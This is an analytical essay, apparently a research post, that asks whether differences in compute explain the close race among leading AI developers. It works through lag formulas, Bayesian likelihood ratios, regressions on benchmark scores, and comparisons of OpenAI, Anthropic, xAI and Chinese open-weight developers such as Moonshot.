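So at the measured compute ratios, the decisiveness thesis itself predicts roughly the close race that happened. Even the most pessimistic row puts xAI only nine months behind OpenAI.

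The last row is more plausible than it looks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixtyfold a year. That is arguably the right rate for a follower, because it is trying to reach a level that somebody has already reached. But if part of the fall comes from copying the leader's methods or training on its outputs, then diffusion helps explain a short lag, along with similar compute.

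### Where the formula is too simple

The proportion of compute that a method saves probably depends on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's account of the experiments. If that pattern holds at the scale of modern training runs, which is a long way to extrapolate, a developer with more compute also gains more from the same idea.

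Scale-dependent efficiency gains push the lag back up. Suppose all growth in efficiency comes from running scale-dependent methods on more compute, so that efficiency is proportional to C^s for some positive s. Effective compute is then proportional to C^(1+s), the leader's advantage becomes (1 + s) × ln r, and the growth rate becomes (1 + s) × g_c. The lag is the advantage divided by the growth rate, so the factors of (1 + s) cancel and leave ln r / g_c, which is the top row of the table. That row assumes no efficiency growth, but it also applies if efficiency grows quickly only because compute does. The actual lag is probably somewhere between that row and the ones below it.

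Developers also grow at different rates, so the growth rate in the formula's denominator has to be the follower's, because the lag is the time the follower needs to reach a fixed target. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending is growing faster than OpenAI's. This shortens Anthropic's predicted lag, both because Anthropic covers a given distance faster and because the distance is shrinking.

Progress may also have sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models have improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models. If the speed-up comes from faster growth in effective compute, a constant compute ratio produces a shorter lag. Conversely, the ratio can widen while the lag stays constant, as it does in *AI 2027*. A developer six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute when effective compute grows tenfold a year, but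 only a tenth when it grows a hundredfold.

On this formula, a leader with a fixed multiple of its rival's compute stays a fixed number of months ahead. Its lead grows only if its effective compute grows faster than its rival's, and even then slowly. If the leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the follower's twelvefold, the lead increases by a little over three months each year. A runaway lead would therefore require more than a large stock of chips, such as models that speed up the leader's research while its rivals' models do not speed up theirs. But a leader with ten times the compute would be about seven to eleven months ahead if efficiency grows between threefold and tenfold a year. Apart from GPT-4, no model has held the top ECI score for much more than three months.

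The predictions also fit individual developers less well than they fit the group. With twelvefold growth in effective compute and m = 1, the formula predicts lags of about two weeks for Google, eight weeks for Anthropic, under three months for Meta and five months for xAI. Google's and Anthropic's ECI lags in the first half of 2026 were within about a week of these predictions, but Meta's and xAI's were longer than predicted. For xAI to be eight months behind, m has to be about 0.5, which would mean xAI got about half as much out of each chip as OpenAI. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, m has to be about 0.25.

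xAI may have been that inefficient, but the formula can't show it, because with a separate value of m for each developer it can reproduce any set of lags exactly.

### What irrelevance predicts at the same ratios

If the irrelevance explanation predicted something very different for these five developers, the measured lags could still settle the matter. One crude way to check is to let compute count for less. Suppose capability depends on efficiency × C^β, where β = 1 gives full weight to compute and β = 0 gives it none. The lag becomes

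L = (β × ln r − ln m) / (β × g_c + g_a)

Set β to 0.2, so that ten times the compute is worth only 1.6 times the efficiency. Keep m at 1 and let efficiency grow threefold a year. A ratio of 2.8 now gives a lag of just under two months, compared with five under the decisiveness thesis. A ratio of 1.5 gives about three weeks, compared with two months. (Gundlach and colleagues have returns that shrink as compute grows, so a fixed β is only a stand-in for their view.)

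The predictions differ by about three months for xAI and just over one month for Anthropic. These differences are too small to distinguish from noise, since a single release shortened xAI's measured lag by more than that, though on a different index. With a tenfold gap in compute, the predictions would be four and eleven months, which would be much easier to tell apart.

### How much should closeness change anyone's mind?

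Most people saw the close race before they saw any figures for compute. David Sacks' post about clustering appeared in August 2025, and Epoch AI published its estimates for the five labs in September 2026. Someone who knew only that the race was close could reasonably have taken the closeness as evidence against the decisiveness thesis. The strength of that evidence depends on what they expected about compute.

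A likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of a close race is:

- 0.8 if compute is decisive and the leaders have similar amounts
- 0.1 if compute is decisive and the leaders have very different amounts
- 0.7 if compute is irrelevant, however much each developer has

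None of these is 1, because one developer could always find much better methods than the rest.

Now take someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the leaders would have similar compute. If compute is decisive, the probability of a close race for this person is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.31, or about 2.3 to 1 in favour of irrelevance. Someone who started at even odds should move to 69% for irrelevance, which is a meaningful shift but far from refuting compute parity.

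Epoch then publishes figures showing that the leaders did have similar compute. The 0.1 no longer applies, so the ratio becomes 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.9 to 1. The same person should now be at 47%, almost back at even odds.

Someone who believed compute was decisive and then saw a close race should have put the probability that the developers had similar compute at 0.24 / 0.31, or 77%. Someone who thought compute was irrelevant had no reason to move from 30%. Finding similar compute therefore favoured the decisiveness thesis by about 2.6 to 1, which slightly more than cancels the earlier 2.3 to 1 in favour of irrelevance. Had Epoch found that one developer had ten times the compute of the others, the combined evidence would have favoured irrelevance by 0.7 / 0.1, or 7 to 1.

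How much a close race should have moved people at first varies a lot with their forecasts of compute:

| Probability given in advance to similar compute | Likelihood ratio for irrelevance, from the close race alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0.9 |

Dean forecast in 2025 that the leader would have only 25% more compute than Google, so for him the close race was little evidence about whether compute matters. People who were sure that one company would corner the supply of chips had the most to explain.

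The exact numbers don't matter much. Once we know that compute is similar, any values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the two remaining probabilities give a ratio between 0.67 and 1.5, which is weak evidence either way. Doubt about Epoch's estimates also makes little difference. If we are only 90% sure that the developers had similar compute, the ratio is 0.96.

Diffusion matters more for people who don't know the compute figures. It could let a developer with far less compute keep up even if compute is decisive. If so, 0.1 is too low, and raising it to 0.4 cuts the initial ratio from 2.3 to about 1.3.

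The calculation also assumes that similar compute was equally likely under both explanations. If it wasn't, similar compute is itself evidence. Suppose its probability is 30% if compute is irrelevant but 50% if compute is decisive, because no serious competitor then lets itself fall behind. The combined ratio is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.8), or about 1.9 to 1 in favour of decisiveness. But decisive compute could also make similar compute less likely, because an early leader would get the best model, then the most customers, and then the money to buy still more chips. If that lowers the probability to 20%, the ratio becomes about 1.3 to 1 in favour of irrelevance.

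Similar compute seems about equally likely under both explanations, at least early in the race. Developers buy chips based on what they believe about compute, and they would hold much the same beliefs for years whether or not they were right.

### Why five similar developers can't reveal the effect of compute

A simpler test would be to check whether, among the five, developers with more compute have better models. The trouble is that the five are too alike. Suppose we fit a straight line:

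log₁₀(effective compute) = a + β × log₁₀(compute) + scatter

If compute gets its full weight, the true slope β is 1. If it is irrelevant, the slope is about 0. The scatter is the variation in efficiency between developers. The standard error of the estimated slope, which says how far it will typically be from the truth, is

standard error = σ / (s × √(n − 1))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scatter, s is the standard deviation of log₁₀ compute and n is the number of developers. For the five developers at the end of 2025, s is about 0.18, so the standard error is σ / 0.36.

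*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from major developers, which implies a σ of 0.63. The standard error is then about 1.7. Even if the true slope were exactly 1, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −2.4 and 4.4. More than a quarter of the time it would be negative, wrongly suggesting that extra compute makes models worse.

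That spread is probably too wide for this purpose, since it includes many small models and people judge a leading developer by its best one. But even if σ is only 0.2, meaning developers typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6, the standard error is still about 0.55, so a true slope of 1 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

Fitting a line to the five developers' ECI scores in mid-June 2026 and their compute at the end of 2025 gives a slope of about 22 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 10 points. With only five data points, the 95% interval runs from about −10 to 55. The decisiveness thesis predicts a slope of about 13 points, if twelvefold annual growth in effective compute is what raises the top score by 14 points a year. The irrelevance explanation predicts a slope near zero. Both predictions are well within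 the interval.

xAI, with the least compute and the lowest score, is responsible for a lot of that slope, which falls to 12 points without it. By September Google had about the second most compute and the lowest rank of the five. Anyone who picks the right month can find a correlation or make it vanish.

Random errors in the compute estimates flatten the fitted line, because compute is on the horizontal axis. If the errors behind Epoch AI's intervals are independent and behave like ordinary measurement noise, a true slope of 1 would appear as roughly 0.7. An analyst who forgot this would lean too far towards concluding that compute is irrelevant.

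Psychologists know the general problem from admissions tests. When a university admits only applicants with high scores, the scores often barely predict which admitted students will do well. It would be wrong to conclude that the test is useless. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called this mistake a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago.

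A second effect, compensatory selection, would remain even if the five had very different amounts of compute. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, illustrate it with basketball. Among 540 NBA players, they found no significant correlation between height and either points scored or overall contribution to winning. A narrow range of heights doesn't explain this, since the players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height helps a great deal, but selection into the league hides its effect, because short players get in only if they are exceptional in other ways, while very tall players can get in largely because they are tall.

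Something similar probably happens with AI developers. People count a company among the leaders because its models are good. A company with a lot of compute can build good models with mediocre methods, but one with little compute needs unusually efficient methods. Among the leaders, companies with less compute therefore tend to have better methods, which makes compute look less important than it is.

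Huber and colleagues point out that if a factor counts towards selection but has no real effect, it should correlate negatively with success among those selected. People list xAI and Meta among the leaders partly because they have giant datacentres. If compute did nothing, the developers on the list with the most compute should therefore tend to have slightly worse models. In June they had better ones, which supports the decisiveness thesis a little, though five developers provide very thin evidence.

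Adding one developer with very different compute would reduce the standard error more than adding several with similar compute. If σ is 0.63, ten extra developers with the same spread of compute as the existing five would reduce the standard error from 1.7 to about 0.9, while a single extra developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would reduce it to about 0.8.

### Is parity an excuse made after the fact?

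The parity explanation can sound like an excuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that its conditions weren't met. People predicted that the company with the most compute would pull away. It didn't, and now their defenders say that no company had a large enough lead in compute for the prediction to apply.

This objection doesn't hold because Epoch AI estimated compute from evidence such as electrical power and company accounts, which doesn't depend on how good anyone's models are. The argument would be circular if the close race were the only evidence for similar compute. As it was, the estimates could have shown a tenfold gap, which would have refuted the parity explanation.

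The case for parity is weaker for Google than for xAI or OpenAI. Google appears to have about as much compute as OpenAI only if one counts just DeepMind's share of its chips, and that share is partly a guess. Counting only that share is reasonable because chips used to rank search results or rented to other companies don't train Gemini, which would be true even if Gemini were far ahead. But someone keen to defend parity would make the same choice simply because it makes the two companies look level.

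The parity explanation also rules out a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute staying close for years by its own efforts. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, such a developer could stay within three months of the leader only by being more than five times as efficient. Even if efficiency alone grows tenfold a year, it would need to be about four times as efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the related point that a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged.

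But the explanation rules this out only if its defenders don't adjust m to fit each result. They could say that a small developer that keeps up must have brilliant engineers, and that a large one that falls behind must be wasting its chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. That may well be right, but if the evidence is that the models were weaker than their compute would predict, it can't independently support the claim that compute determines quality.

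Independent evidence about efficiency is scarce. Mertens and colleagues estimated how efficient each developer was compared with small developers, but for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. Until someone measures efficiency better, defenders of parity should say in advance how large a difference in m they would accept. If they set the limit at a factor of two or three, a company that kept pace with a tenth of the compute would refute the explanation.

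The irrelevance explanation needs the same discipline. Its defenders rarely state the minimum compute a developer needs, so when a developer with little compute falls behind, they can always reply that it had less than the minimum.

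## Evidence from developers with far less compute

Compute varies too little among the five leaders to show its effect, so we have to look at much smaller developers too. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this in a study of 809 models, where a model at the 95th percentile of training compute used about 1,300 times as much as one at the 5th. Chinese developers are a more direct comparison, because they compete with the leaders while spending far less on compute.

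### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues studied models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and estimated training compute from each model's size and the amount of text it learned from. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

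Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which suits a test with a maximum score because a rise from 90% to 95% is larger in log-odds than a rise from 50% to 55%. The period term captures improvements in methods that spread across the whole field. The developer term captures how well a company does compared with others using the same compute, and the residual captures what is specific to one model.

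Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, which corresponds to a rise of 0.79 × log₁₀(2.8), or 0.35. That would take a model from 70% to about 77%, compared with 84% for ten times the compute. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 80% around the 77% estimate.

Dividing a developer's effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the effect as a multiple of compute. By this measure, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are about 10, 9 and 13 times, but they are too imprecise to show whether xAI was only half as efficient as OpenAI, as the lag formula suggests.

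After the regression removes differences between periods and developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company can therefore train two models with the same compute in the same year and get very different results.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale. The best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's edge over Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without superior access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

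### Progress over years and gaps on one day

That conclusion goes further than the frontier result supports. GPT-4.5 had almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, a ratio so large that almost any plausible coefficient would make compute the main cause. The result explains well why models in 2025 were better than models in 2023, but rivals on any one date differ much less in training compute.

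We can use the same regression to predict how often the developer with more compute will have the better model. Suppose two developers are equally efficient on average, each releases one model on the same day, and the 41-fold spread describes how much individual models vary. A developer with 2.8 times its rival's compute then has the better model about 69% of the time, and one with ten times the compute has it about 87% of the time. A tenfold advantage is therefore strong, but we could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single pair of models.

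The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful because it starts from Llama 2 70B, which was not really at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and Epoch AI scores it 13 points higher on the ECI. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. From that starting point, compute grew about 190-fold and contributed 1.8 in log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still more than twice the contribution of shared progress.

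The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from LifeArchitect, a website that publishes estimates for models whose developers disclose little. It implies about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's numbers, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and scale still contributed the most. But the contributions they list for that version add up to 1.2, while the total they state is 2.5 and the scores imply a gain of 1.8. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight, though the ranking of causes may well be correct.

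A less prominent result favours the irrelevance explanation. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among the smaller models but by only 0.47 among the larger ones. With the lower coefficient, 2.8 times the compute takes a model from 70% to 74%, and ten times takes it to 79%. We would expect this if returns to compute shrink at large scales. However, each half contains only 61 models, and the compute estimates are least reliable for large closed models. Errors in those estimates would also flatten the slope. The coefficient also did not fall over time, as it should have if returns were shrinking as models grew.

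The regression has two more limits, which have opposite effects on how much compute appears to matter. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because their data don't include the compute that such models use while answering. Including these models makes progress at the frontier look less dependent on scale, though scale remains the biggest factor. The regression also counts only the compute that went into each model. A developer that runs thousands of experiments to find a better training method will therefore look efficient, even if it could run them only because it had so many chips. Some of what the regression attributes to a company's skill may be an effect of its total compute.

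### Newer models with known training compute

Epoch's data allow a rough version of the same test on newer models. These seven models all came out between July and September 2025, so progress over time hardly affects the comparison. The GLM models are made by Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
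| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 141.2 |

A straight line fitted to these data rises by 3.3 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training compute (standard error 1.3). Without Grok 4, the slope is 6.3 (standard error 1.8). The decisiveness thesis in its pure form predicts a slope of about 13. Models trained with more compute did tend to score higher, but the increase was a quarter to a half of what the thesis predicts.

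I would not put much weight on seven data points, and Epoch calls the three largest compute figures speculative. Still, the comparison covers a 170-fold range of compute, far wider than the range among the five leaders, and the shortfall is clear. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148.2 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute.

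### How much less compute the Chinese developers have

These companies differ in more than training compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic that year, or at least 24 times as much as Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

As well as limited money, Chinese developers face US restrictions on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China, mostly versions it had weakened to comply with the rules. More than half the chips from China's main manufacturer were defective, compared with about 10% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Huawei's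 software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so Chinese developers prefer to train on Nvidia chips when they can get them.

In April 2025, Lennart Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* put the United States' total compute advantage over China at roughly tenfold. A chart in RAND's 2025 reprint of the essay, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, shows the US with 77% of total compute and China with 12%, which is closer to sixfold. We can't infer from either ratio how much compute a single Chinese developer has, because dozens of them share the national supply and some rent chips abroad.

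This matters most for Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips through Alibaba, in an unknown location. With only those chips, it would have had nearly 90 times less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it almost certainly had more. The US government says that Moonshot also bought newer Blackwell systems and rented foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes an attempt to get more compute in Europe. The tenfold figure for Zhipu and MiniMax may be far too high or far too low for Moonshot.

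### How far behind their models are

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on the Intelligence Index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Meta's Muse Wonder, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). For a few weeks, Moonshot had a better public model on this index than Google or Meta, despite being short of chips.

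*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on a different Artificial Analysis index, which keeps scores comparable over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. Moonshot's own lag was only 52 days when measured by the date customers could first use the model.

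Some open-weight developers have plenty of compute, though. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Ergo, from Amazon, which has enough chips to rent them to Anthropic. Ergo was about six months behind the leader and three months behind Moonshot. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many chips were used to train Ergo, but having access to them was evidently not enough to catch up.

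Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on the ECI between January and May 2026. It leniently counted a model as having caught up unless the older leader was significantly better. Requiring a higher score increased the lag to six months. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress of 14 points a year.

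The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, which are probably the better guide because developers can't tune their models to them. Experience at the research firm SemiAnalysis also suggests that test scores can understate the lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they selected.

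Cloutier and colleagues also argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out how it did so. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, the models that began the next era, that of AI agents. These figures measure the time taken to match a particular model, and the leaders had improved on it by then. The cycles are a reason not to read too much into the lag in any one month.

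Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. Earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Such a lag can also have causes other than compute. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. This doesn't affect Barry's estimate, which rests on a different developer's model, but it could distort later estimates.

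### What has to offset the gap

With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the lag formula puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute about 11 months behind. If that developer is only three months behind, the leader has just 12^0.25, or about 1.86, times as much effective compute. The smaller developer must therefore be getting 10 / 1.86, or about 5.4, times as much effective compute as the leader from each unit of compute. The table repeats the calculation for the other lags and for the 24-fold gap between OpenAI and the two smaller Chinese developers.

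| Measure | Lag in months | Offset needed for a tenfold gap | Offset needed for a 24-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka's comparison, December 2026 | 3 | 5.4 | 13 |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 | 2.9 to 4.4 | 7 to 10 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 2.3 to 2.9 | 6 to 7 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 3 to 5 |

For a tenfold gap, the overall and cybersecurity lags imply an offset of roughly 2.5 to 5. Someone who trusts only the private benchmarks has little left to explain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required offset falls to 4 for a three-month lag and 1.4 for a lag of six and a half months.

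These lags don't settle the argument between decisiveness and irrelevance. If compute counts for only a fifth as much, the formula predicts a lag of four months for a tenfold gap, close to the lag in the public scores. The decisiveness thesis predicts 11 months, close to the lag in the private scores. Defenders of parity could also reasonably have allowed in advance for an offset of two or three, but not for an offset of five if the smaller developer achieved it by its own efforts.

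Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company couldn't simply scale up compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot says that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from scaling as Kimi K2 did, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. K2 came out a year earlier, so this gain is no faster than the threefold yearly gain that the lag formula assumes for every developer.

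Epoch AI doubts that developers with far less compute can out-invent the leaders, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute. It expects copying and distillation to help them more, with distillation perhaps giving a several-fold gain, but thinks the two combined would probably still give less than tenfold. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found it surprising that the leaders' advantage in compute had not produced a growing lead.

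### One good model needs few chips

Heim had a different explanation for why Chinese models were so close. A developer with few chips can still make one excellent model if it concentrates its chips on that model, but it can't run as many experiments, train several large models at once or serve as many customers.

Two developers can use equal amounts of compute for a training run despite a ninetyfold gap in their total compute, as long as the larger one uses most of its compute for other things. Suppose Moonshot had only the 20,000 Hopper chips, each running at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for an H100. In three months the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly Epoch's estimate for all of GPT-5's training. They could have trained Kimi K2.5 in little more than a week.

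If so, some of the offset in the table comes from the smaller developer putting a larger share of its compute into the model that everyone tests, rather than from greater efficiency. That can't explain all of the offset, since the Chinese models in Epoch's data also had much less training compute than GPT-5. Epoch also found that MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they weren't putting all their compute into one model.

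The shortage clearly affects customers. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In October, some subscribers to Kimi K3.1 Pro complained that a few complex tasks nearly used up their monthly allowance (Huxiu, 2026, *KIMI之殇*). One estimated that the previous plan had provided almost twice as much use for the same price.

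Heim thinks this is where the American advantage lies. If AI systems work like remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many of them, including on AI research. A benchmark score measures how good one employee is, not how many a developer can run. The decisiveness thesis could therefore be false of the quality of the best public model but true of the amount of work a developer gets done. Once AI systems did most of the research, as they do in *AI 2027*, the difference in the amount of work would start to affect model quality too.

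## Cases where compute and model quality came apart

The five American leaders differ much less in compute from one another than from Moonshot or Zhipu. Even so, three of the five produced models that looked surprisingly good or bad for their compute. Anthropic overtook OpenAI, which had more compute. xAI built a giant data centre and then rented it to a competitor. Meta owned more chips than OpenAI rented, yet its models were months behind OpenAI's.

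Whether each case counts for or against the thesis that compute is decisive depends on how much compute each company could use while building its models.

### OpenAI's memo to investors

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put its own electrical capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and estimated Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI expected its own capacity to reach the low double digits in 2027 and described its lead as "materially ahead and widening".

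OpenAI had reasons to emphasize its computing power that week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just announced a more powerful model called Mythos, and both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic was also winning customers. According to Quartz, its share of US companies' spending on AI had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%.

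OpenAI was right that compute had become "a product constraint". Anthropic was limiting customers' usage in each five-hour period and at peak times. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic's core services were available only about 99.1% of the time, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year.

The shortage may also have kept Anthropic's best model from the public. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, citing safety. The analyst Ben Thompson suggested that Anthropic might have lacked the capacity to offer it more widely, and OpenAI pointed its investors to his analysis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* mentions similar doubts, but adds that most customers would probably have used smaller models distilled from the large one anyway.

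OpenAI also claimed in the memo that each new generation of infrastructure lets it train more capable models. GPT-5.5 took the lead about two weeks later, which at first seemed to support the claim. But Anthropic had caught up by June and was ahead by October, so the company that started the year with less compute had the strongest public model by the end.

### How much OpenAI's advantage was worth

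The table shows the size of OpenAI's advantage on several measures. The third column uses the lag formula, assuming equal efficiency and twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute. The last column gives the chance that OpenAI has the better model on a given day, if compute counts fully and individual models vary in efficiency as much as Mertens and colleagues found. For 2027 I follow Epoch AI, which takes "low double-digit" to mean 12 gigawatts for illustration.

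| Measure | OpenAI's amount as a multiple of Anthropic's | Predicted lag for Anthropic, in months | Chance that OpenAI has the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 2025 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 56% |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.5 | 2 | 58% |
| Cloud spending, 2025 | 2.4 | 4 | 67% |
| Power, end of 2027 (memo's forecast) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2 to 2.6 | 58–60% |
| Compute spending, third quarter of 2026 | about 1.25 | 1 | 54% |

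Even if OpenAI's forecast fully comes true, the widening gap would add only two to five weeks to its predicted lead. The gap in gigawatts would be very large, but Anthropic's capacity would be growing so fast that it would soon reach any level OpenAI had already reached.

Anthropic's lead in late 2026 is weak evidence against the decisiveness thesis. With a 1.5-fold compute disadvantage, Anthropic should have the better model 42% of the time if compute counts fully and 50% of the time if compute is irrelevant. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.50 / 0.42, or about 1.2 to 1 in favour of irrelevance.

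Cloud spending is stronger evidence for the irrelevance explanation. Anthropic's bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its models had drawn level by mid-2026. Using this 2.4-fold difference in spending raises the likelihood ratio to 1.5 to 1, which is still weak evidence. The spending figures also probably exaggerate the gap in research compute, since Anthropic used a larger share of its compute for research and training than OpenAI did.

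### Checking the forecast

Anthropic's spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. One of the main reasons was its rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which OpenAI could not have allowed for because Anthropic announced it on 6 May, four weeks after the memo.

SpaceX reported in its filings that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied about $5 billion of its $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue, or 34.5%. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. If so, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to the owner of a competing AI developer.

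Anthropic's spending has moved closer to OpenAI's, but the gap in power capacity may not have narrowed. Anthropic began 2026 with about 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon aimed to bring about 1 gigawatt of its Trainium chips online for Anthropic during the year, and Colossus 1 provided more than 0.3 gigawatts. The total is about 2.7 gigawatts, not counting the other chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX or any new capacity from Google. OpenAI's forecast of 3 to 4 gigawatts could be about right, though outside forecasters expected 5 to 6. Anthropic could also have spent nearly as much as OpenAI but got less for it, because it was buying in a hurry.

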